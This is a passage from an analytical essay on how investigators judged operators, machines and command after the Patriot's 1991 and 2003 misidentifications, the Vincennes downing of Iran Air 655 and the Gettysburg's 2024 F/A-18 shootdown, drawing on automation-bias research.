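| 30 January 1991 | General Schwarzkopf, the US commander | 33 destroyed out of 33 |
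| 15 February 1991 | President Bush, at a Raytheon plant | 41 intercepted out of 42 |
| March 1991 | The Army | 96% success |
| May 1991 | The Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | The Army | 59% success, with high confidence in destroyed warheads for 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead for about 9% |

The Army and Raytheon both gained from the high numbers. Hildreth notes that the Patriot's reputation helped justify budget requests for improving it and for wider missile defences. Raytheon's employees also helped evaluate their own product. The House committee found that the Army had paid the company $520,000 to analyse the Patriot's performance in the war.

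The evidence behind the early figures was poor. Davis found that one of the Army's two main sources was the spreadsheet compiled from those telephone calls, in which operators sometimes reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The other was a draft study of damage on the ground, based on one engineer's 24 days in Saudi Arabia. The study counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage, although some units had not looked for any.

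The battery's computer could also mislead its crew. It reported a "probable kill" when a Patriot exploded near the target's calculated position. The House committee noted that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired headed for debris or false targets.

News cameras provided some independent evidence. *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) examined press footage that the Army had ignored in its assessments, and found many misses. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to the House committee, objected that a Scud travels 35 metres between one video frame and the next, so the film can make a hit look like a late explosion. This is a fair objection to a miss of 30 or 40 metres, but Postol replied that most of the misses he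 had measured were hundreds of metres.

Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, reviewed the technical objections to the video study and found them largely unconvincing. A reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argued that Postol and Lewis had defined success so strictly that failure was almost guaranteed. The Patriot's defenders also argued that dozens of Scuds had caused surprisingly little destruction, but some warheads were duds, others fell in open country, and Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode.

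GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say exactly how well the Patriot had performed, because the Army had not collected the data. Its 9% figure is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, so the true rate could be higher. The high official figures are still much less credible than the account of the clock error, which outsiders could check from the code and the arithmetic.

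In April 1992 the Army estimated that Patriots had hit 70% of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia. If that was right, the clock error probably caused the 28 soldiers' deaths. But the Scud would probably have got through anyway if the true rate was close to 9%. The Army's defence of the Patriot's record therefore makes its failure to warn the crew look more serious.

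## Judging the operators against the machine's record

Unlike the Patriot battery at Dhahran, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes recorded what its radar and computers were doing. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members said they had fired at a descending aircraft that was sending a fighter's identification code, but the ship's tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily and sent a code of the kind airliners use.

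### Seven minutes in two versions

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, displays and missiles. That morning the ship's helicopter reported gunfire from small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes and a frigate, the Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the Vincennes's two guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information centre, where the captain and his team worked.

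Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the command investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense first released his findings that August, with many passages blanked out, in the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The department later declassified a fuller text of the *Formal Investigation* (1988). The table draws on both versions.

| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What the crew reported then or recalled later |
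|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away, sending code 6760 in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet and climbing; still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a military code, Mode II 1100, and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles | The captain's air-warfare officer tells the regional commander that an F-14 is approaching; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
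| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 nautical miles | One operator recalls it starting to descend between 25 and 20 nautical miles |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles | The air-warfare officer recalls continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet at about 380 knots; the captain turns the firing key | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
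| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet when the first missile hits | Another operator recalls 7,000 feet |

The tapes are the more reliable record. The frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its crew also saw it climbing and read out code 6760 in a radio warning. Analysts could reconstruct from the tapes which buttons most console operators had pressed. But they could not extract data from the system behind the displays used by the captain, the air-warfare officer and the officer directing the gun battle, so they could not reconstruct what those three had done.

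The crew's version reached the public first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared each of these statements with Fogarty's findings. The speed had probably come from the ship, which reported 445 knots, or about 512 miles an hour, when the airliner was flying at about 437 miles an hour.

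### How an airliner got a fighter's code

Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes, including Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. Aegis automatically queried the airliner and matched each answer to the airliner's track. The tapes contain no Mode II code for that track.

The identification supervisor was also using a separate device that displayed transponder replies from a selected stretch of range, called the range gate. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which placed the gate over the airport. The gate had to be moved by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew towards the ship. The air over the Gulf that day bent radio signals along the surface, so the ship could pick up transponders well beyond the usual distance. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from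 a military aircraft parked at the airport.

The crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed. The supervisor may already have been expecting a fighter. Several people recalled hearing "F-14" from the ship's signals-intelligence room, although the operator there denied saying it.

### Why did the crew think it was descending?

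The false descent is harder to explain, and Fogarty's team did not settle on one cause. The coordinator was calling out updates over a crowded internal voice circuit. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have given only the range, which others took for altitude, or might have confused range and altitude on his display. This is plausible because the aircraft was at 12,000 feet when it was 14 nautical miles away, and just under 13,000 feet at 10 nautical miles. Anyone who heard "fourteen, twelve, ten" and took the figures for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was diving.

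Another explanation involves track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while the Sides gave it 4131. The computers matched both tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British destroyer's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got the data for that aircraft, which was 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

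Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up over the data link because two aircraft never held the airliner's new number at once. That rules out a mix-up by the computers, but a person could still have asked about the old number. The 448 knots is also very close to the 445 the ship reported, and the airliner never flew that fast before the missiles hit it, though the match could be a coincidence. Only one operator is known to have called up the wrong aircraft, and the coordinator remembered that the number had changed.

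Some of the operators' memories must have formed after the shot. Fogarty found that one operator's figure of 7,800 feet matched the falling aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Even the timing of the coordinator's reports is uncertain. He testified that he reported falling altitude when the aircraft was 11 nautical miles away, possibly 10, and again at 9. On the tapes, the aircraft was 12 nautical miles away at 06:54:00 and closing by about one nautical mile every nine seconds. If the coordinator remembered the ranges correctly, the captain turned the key before the first of these reports. Fogarty instead placed the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. A recording of the voice circuit could have settled this, but that circuit is not on the ship's list of recorded circuits.

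### How the admirals divided the fault

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently, that no one in the navy had been negligent, and that there should be no disciplinary or administrative action. Two navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the coordinator to unconsciously distort what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain, Will Rogers, was in the middle of a gun battle and decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. Fogarty judged him prudent. He also said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards the fighting.

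His superiors disagreed with him and with each other. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, rejected the recommendation to take no action and issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer. A small readout in front of the officer gave the aircraft's altitude, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Instead the officer passed on other people's reports as fact. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Crist thought the officer's last report, of a rapid descent, might have been pivotal.

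Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude report had decided anything. He went further than Fogarty by writing that Iran bore the principal responsibility, and he recommended cancelling the censure. He argued that the officer's conduct was not culpable and that a letter of censure was meant to be private, which was impossible after so much publicity. On 19 August Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn.

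Crist's case against the officer is more specific than Crowe's defence of him. Crowe's point about publicity has no bearing on whether the officer should have checked the readout, and Crowe had himself falsely told the public that the aircraft was diving. But Crist's censure was also incomplete, because Fogarty had found that the captain's changes to the watch made this officer responsible for the air defence of both the ship and the force, and made him a radio talker as well, which left him less able to assess the aircraft independently. The junior coordinator who might have checked his reports had not finished qualifying for the post.

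### What the public could not read

The public version omits Fogarty's finding that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, but includes radio warnings in which the crew claimed to be in international waters. The U.S. Department of Defense also withheld the fact that track number 4474 had been reused, nearly all the rules of engagement, and Crist's order to correct a standing instruction to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

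The junior coordinator's errors at his console were also missing. The tapes show him repeatedly pressing "engage" while the system prompted him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, a colleague asked more than 20 times for an authorisation that the coordinator had not completed.

The need for secrecy can justify withholding the rules of engagement, but it is a poor reason to hide the ship's position, because Iranian forces had been fighting the ship and probably knew where it was.

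In the fuller text, Rogers "reasonably believed" that the aircraft was hostile, and his prudence is judged on the information "available to and used by" him. The public version omits "reasonably" and refers only to the information he used. The information available on his ship included a correct altitude and a civilian code, so a finding that he acted prudently is much easier to defend if it considers only what he used.

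Neither version is complete. The public version includes Fogarty's recommendation against discipline, the censure, and Crowe's argument for cancelling it, all of which are blacked out in the fuller text.

### The challenges from outside

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, ran its own inquiry in 1988 but relied largely on the navy's account of events inside the ship. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) collects American diplomats' recollections. In it, John Buche, who dealt with ICAO, remembered a government in "full damage-control mode".

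ICAO concluded that the pilots either were not listening to the civil distress frequency or did not realise that the warnings were meant for them. Crowe had called their failure to monitor that frequency and respond significantly negligent. Fogarty's evidence is more favourable to them. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not use. It sent three on the civil frequency, addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Only a fourth civil warning, from the Sides, gave the code that the pilots would have recognised as their own. In March 1989 ICAO's Council deplored the loss of life and cited errors in identifying the aircraft, but did not condemn the United States.

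The ship's position became a public issue in July 1992. John Barry and Roger Charles reported in a Newsweek article, "Sea of Lies", that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. On the ABC programme Nightline, Crowe acknowledged that it had. He later denied to the House Armed Services Committee that there had been a cover-up.

The ship's position affects how far Captain Rogers can plead lack of time, because he was partly responsible for being in a gun battle there. It does not change what the displays showed or whether anyone misread them. The ship was also about a mile from the centreline of the airway when it fired. Rogers took the aircraft's direct approach as a sign of attack, but an airliner following that route would have approached in much the same way.

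In February 1996 the two governments settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice before the court could rule on responsibility. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The payment covered 248 Iranians, an average of about $249,000 each. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, gives the figure as $213,103.45 per passenger, which is the total divided by all 290 dead.

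### "The machine worked, the men erred"

Before the findings were published, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the crew would be blamed. It added that navy officials had feared for the reputation of Aegis, which was already controversial. The verdict is correct about the radar and the computers. Crowe also noted, fairly, that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

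It is much less convincing about the displays. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but the four large screens that the captain and his senior officers relied on could not show it in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on each console's small readout, so an officer had to remember earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The identification device could also show a response from one aircraft when the operator had selected another. These two flaws made the system badly suited to distinguishing airliners from fighters near a busy airport, however accurate its data.

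The proposed remedies support the same conclusion. Fogarty asked the navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested showing the words "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci announced psychological testing of the crews and changes to the displays.

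The best argument for the official verdict is that the displays did not make the error unavoidable. Two people on the same ship recalled readings above 10,000 feet late in the approach, and the air-warfare officer had the correct figure in front of him. So the design can explain why the mistake was easy to make without excusing everyone who made it. An investigator who finds that "the system performed as designed" still has to ask whether the designers had provided for the job the crew was doing. The same question applies to the autopilot on Air France Flight 447.

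### The Gettysburg: a known fault and a harsher verdict

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target, but both crew members ejected just before it struck and survived. The other missed.

The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that day and then defended itself against drones and missiles for several hours. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people aboard the cruiser had identified the lost jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

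The navy published its findings on 4 December 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). According to Task & Purpose, investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it.

The equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports regular outages of Link 16, the network the ships and aircraft use to share their positions, and repeated identification friend or foe (IFF) failures that the strike group had left largely unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also reports problems with the radars on the cruiser and the group's early-warning aircraft.

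A new watch team had taken over while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts. Investigators still found "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly.

The navy's summary, quoted by Janes, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a mistake. These are mainly failings of people and organisation. The list omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, which the full investigation covers. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the equipment had worked.

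The two captains were judged by different standards. According to a press account reposted by Ubirata Online, the Gettysburg investigators found the shots wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain, but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. In the public version of his report, Fogarty judged Rogers on the information Rogers used. Rogers would probably have failed the Gettysburg standard too, because correct data was available on his ship.

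Part of the difference may be fair. The Gettysburg was escorting a carrier whose jets were due back, so its captain had a strong reason to expect friendly aircraft. But the navy also had more to lose by criticising the Vincennes. The Gettysburg's captain had shot down one of the navy's own aircraft, while the government of the Vincennes's victims was preparing legal claims.

The consequences are less clear than the criticism. The navy said only that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" over accidents during the deployment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Gettysburg's captain left the ship after a standard two-year tour.

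### What could the operator see?

Judging an operator fairly starts with what the equipment showed at that position at that moment. On this test the Gettysburg's new watch team has a good defence, because nobody had told them that the IFF equipment was faulty and that a missing reply therefore meant little. The stronger case is against whoever knew about the fault and failed to tell the new team at the change of watch.

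The Vincennes's air-warfare officer fares worse, because his own console showed the correct altitude. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can persist even when the contrary evidence is in plain view.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how an automated aid affected 80 students performing simulated flight tasks. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without the aid. When the instruments contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

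The first result resembles the Gettysburg case, in which the crew seems to have given too much weight to a silent identification system. The Vincennes case resembles it less closely. Its crew trusted one misleading device and then one another, while disregarding the more accurate part of the machine, so it would be wrong to call the whole episode automation bias.

Honest witnesses can remember things that were not there. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, professional airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning that their other instruments did not support. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had never appeared. The Vincennes crew's memories of a dive could have formed in a similar way, so they are not good evidence that anyone lied.

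### How much time was there?

Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar detection and the missile's impact, but Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the final decision. The air-warfare officer had longer. By Crist's account, he was describing an attack to the captain for the last minute and forty seconds. Reading one number takes a second or two, so lack of time alone does not excuse him. But he was also working the radio and following the gun battle, and an investigator should consider the tasks competing for a person's attention as well as the time available.

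Who caused the shortage also matters. Rogers helped choose where his ship was, though not when the airliner took off, and the identification supervisor controlled neither.

### Would a competent substitute have done the same?

The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test, in which investigators consider whether another person with the same training and experience would probably have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual does little to prevent a repeat.

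The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat, because it would not pass close to his ship, gave off no fighter radar signals and was of a type with little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a routine airliner. But nobody was shooting at the Sides, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. The comparison shows that a competent crew with a better view of the situation could judge the aircraft correctly, but not that it would have done so aboard the Vincennes.

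A fairer test would be for investigators to put several trained crews through a replay of the same seven minutes, with the same displays, noise and false F-14 report, and count how many fired. The case for blaming the operators would be weak if eight crews in ten fired and strong if only one in ten did. Investigators would have to hide the aircraft's true identity from the crews, because anyone who knows the outcome will find the clues obvious.

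Experiments on experienced people suggest that many substitutes would fail. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

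Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) used a task closer to the ship's, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. They then showed some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If trained crews behave similarly, a short course on a new system could make over-reliance worse. The participants were members of the public who were not under attack, so the study doesn't show how military crews would perform, but it does give a reason to test them.

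On present evidence, the identification supervisor has the strongest defence of anyone in the Vincennes crew. He made a mistake that the device made easy, and Aegis gave no clear warning that the code belonged to another aircraft. The air-warfare officer's defence is weaker because checking reports before they reached the captain was central to his job. Rogers is harder to judge. Relying on his team was reasonable in a gun battle, but he had arranged that team and taken his ship into the battle. Imagining a substitute in his place for only the last minute would not test those two decisions, because the substitute would inherit them.

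## Judging the rules, training and command behind the shot

An operator can follow their training exactly and still kill the wrong people. The fault may then be with whoever designed the training, wrote the rules or arranged the chain of command. The US Army faced this problem after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot batteries in that war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and in the other two the batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

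### A Tornado taken for a missile

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry into their deaths.

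An American Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun to descend. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Neither of the two men aboard had tried to eject.

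By Hawley's count, no American Patriot engaged a real anti-radiation missile during the invasion. A crew believed it was shooting one down only once, and the target was the Tornado.

### The British board's eight factors

The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It then listed eight contributory factors, starting with the way the Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles. The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered IFF queries. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, points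 out that the Army sends Patriots to many countries and needs them to recognise many missiles. The Army therefore has a good reason to keep a broad list, but this doesn't justify using all of it in every war.

The board also faulted the rules of engagement, which did not stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled. The published summary does not quote them, so outsiders cannot tell what further check the rules should have required.

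Firing doctrine and training also contributed. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but the crew had little basis for weighing that danger against the chance of a mistake. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

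The battery was also working "autonomously", by which the board meant that the battery was operating apart from its battalion, not that it fired without human approval. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of what was flying. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

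Two factors concerned IFF. Coalition aircraft used Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, which is not. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, possibly because it had no proper link to headquarters. The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered a single query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that the cockpit had given no warning. It ruled out the navigator having switched the transponder off.

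The last two factors were the route and the instructions to aircrew. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners who wrote them had not considered where the Patriots were and which way they were likely to fire. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

Some of these factors probably made no difference that night. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied even with the Mode 1 codes loaded. The misleading instructions also seem irrelevant, because the crew did not know that their IFF had failed. Both faults might have killed someone on another flight, so a board trying to prevent a repeat had good reason to list them. But an investigator assigning blame for these two deaths would need to show that the faults affected the outcome, which the published summary does not do.

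The time the crew had to decide also matters, but the sources disagree about it. Hawley says they had under ten seconds in the Tornado case, while the British board says about a minute. The board's figure is more convincing because the board had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. Hawley may have confused the Tornado case with that of the F/A-18, since he gives his figure while discussing ballistic missiles, and the Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as one. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery whether it recognised the aircraft, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the system's label.

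### Central Command's shorter answer

The US military announced its own findings in the same month. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported them from officials at US Central Command, which ran the war. The officials said that a failure of the aircraft's transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reported that the British defence minister Ivor Caplin, by contrast, said "no single cause was to blame".

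Differences in evidence cannot easily explain this. The two countries ran their inquiries in parallel and shared information, and the British board praised the US Army's help. The two inquiries also agreed on the most important facts about the crew and the transponder.

National interest is a more plausible explanation. The transponder was British, while the classification criteria, rules of engagement and training were American, so an announcement that mentioned only the transponder suited the US Army. Britain had an interest too, but its summary reported faults in the RAF's own aircraft and instructions, which makes its criticism of the Patriot more credible.

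The two documents also addressed different questions. A finding that the crew followed the rules largely settles whether anyone deserves punishment, but a board trying to prevent a repeat still has to ask whether the rules were good.

Most of the difference, though, may lie in what each side chose to publish. Hawley, who read the classified reports of the American boards of inquiry, quotes the Army's description of the Patriot as "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The investigators also criticised training built on "rote drills". Their conclusions about training were therefore at least as harsh as the British ones. It is unclear whether Central Command's announcement summarised the same report that Hawley quotes, but its readers would not have learned that the Army held these views.

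BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that Andrew Walker, a British coroner sitting in Oxford, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". Walker criticised the decision to place the battery so close to a busy flight path and found that its crew had been inadequately trained. The RAF board had described the same crew as "fully trained". Both statements can be true if the soldiers had completed a course that did not prepare them for the job.

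### A Patriot attacked, and a second jet lost

Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the jet attacked because the battery had mistakenly tracked it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) adds that the pilot took the radar for an enemy missile site. The two accounts are compatible, since a pilot whose instruments warn of a missile radar has reason to expect a shot.

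On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq when two Patriot missiles hit the jet and killed him. They were PAC-3s, a newer type built to strike the target directly instead of exploding nearby. Central Command announced in December 2004 that the Patriot system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

That describes the mistake but doesn't explain it. A descending Tornado can look somewhat like an anti-radiation missile, but a ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound, and an F/A-18 flying home does not, so broad criteria alone are unlikely to explain White's death.

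The physicist Theodore Postol, who had exposed the Patriot's poor record in 1991, suggested to MIT Technology Review that the missile existed only in the computer. On this theory, it happened as follows:

1. The Army placed several Patriot batteries close together, all transmitting at once.
2. One battery's radar picked up signals that another had sent.
3. Its computer treated them as echoes of its own signals and calculated a position for an object that was not there.
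4. The computer matched this false object to a real aircraft nearby, and the crew saw a missile.

Postol also argued that the interceptors changed course considerably to reach the friendly aircraft. If so, their homing systems locked on to aircraft flying very differently from the interceptors' intended targets, which would be a separate fault.

The theory explains how a jet in level flight could appear as a ballistic missile, and the defence analyst John Pike told the magazine that the Army had never trained with so many batteries so close together. But the theory remains a hypothesis, and no test of it is public. Engineers could have tested it by placing the same radars the same distances apart, flying an F/A-18 past them, then switching one radar off to see whether the false missile disappeared.

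Knowing that the missile was false does not settle who decided to fire. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, nobody quite did. The battery's launchers were on standby when the missile appeared on the screen, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the crew to bring them to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

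If this account is right, the Patriot was working as an autonomous weapon at that moment, and the officer's order had an effect the officer did not intend. The fault would lie partly in the Patriot's setting and partly in procedures that let one person change the launchers' status without confirming what the computer would do next. Blaming the crew for trusting the machine would overlook these faults, because the order left the crew no separate decision to make.

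### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published a summary of its classified study of the Patriot's performance. It called the system a "substantial success" against Iraqi missiles but identified three problems.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF), which had performed very poorly. A passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* calls this "not exactly a surprise", and the board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. According to McCarthy's summary of the report, IFF Mode 4 had already done badly in many training exercises. The Tornado's failed transponder was therefore an example of a known weakness, since the system relied on a reply from every friendly aircraft and one was bound to fail to reply.

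The board also found that air-defence units knew too little about what was around them. Planners tended to assume that systems routinely shared data, but in practice "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes.

The remaining problem was the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which people would react too slowly, so they made much of the system automatic. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, about one for every 4,600 flights. More than 60 American and allied batteries were monitoring the sky, which created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly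 aircraft.

This ratio matters because even a low error rate per flight can make a large share of warnings false. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would report about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that trusted every report would be wrong nearly half the time. The actual record was better, with two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights, but as Hawley notes, they made up two of 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew deciding whether to fire therefore needs to know how often such warnings are false.

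The board recommended that operators be more involved in choosing and approving targets. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that the Army had given the Patriots too much autonomy. That is only partly right for the Tornado, because a crew did decide to fire, though they had only the computer's label and a silent transponder to go on. Asking people to approve more shots would have helped little unless they also had better information and training in when to doubt the label.

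A spokesman for Raytheon, which made the Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortcomings, identification and awareness of the surroundings, were not limited to the Patriot. This was true, but it left out the board's criticism of the Patriot's own software and displays.

### Trained to trust the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to find out how the Army had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable. He was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation".

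Hawley traces that trust to decisions made long before the war. The team's explanation begins with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The Patriot's developers gave little thought to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train operators for them. As upgrades automated more of the work, the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army trained and tested crews much as before.

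Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could.

According to Hawley, the Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question. The people who trained crews therefore came to believe, partly because of the inflated official figures, that the system rarely made mistakes.

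Crews practised fixed routines, and evaluators tested them on those routines. Inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions in the control stations. Hawley concludes that the operators did what the Army had taught them and warns against blaming them too much.

Hawley's account deserves considerable weight because he works for the Army and criticises his own profession. His field, which the Army calls MANPRINT, is meant to ensure that people can operate Army equipment. He writes that the field's specialists missed the two biggest problems for 20 years, even though the Vincennes case had already shown some of them. But his evidence includes classified reports that outsiders cannot check, and he set out to explain the general pattern rather than each step of the two shootdowns. Hindsight also makes it easier to call an accident almost inevitable.

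McCarthy takes a similar approach, using a method developed by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, to look for missing controls at every level of an organisation. The method deliberately leaves out blame, on the grounds that blame gets in the way of understanding. It is good at showing why one failed transponder was enough to kill two people. McCarthy notes that the battery had only one way of identifying the Tornado, because without a data link it had neither Mode 1 codes nor information from other sensors.

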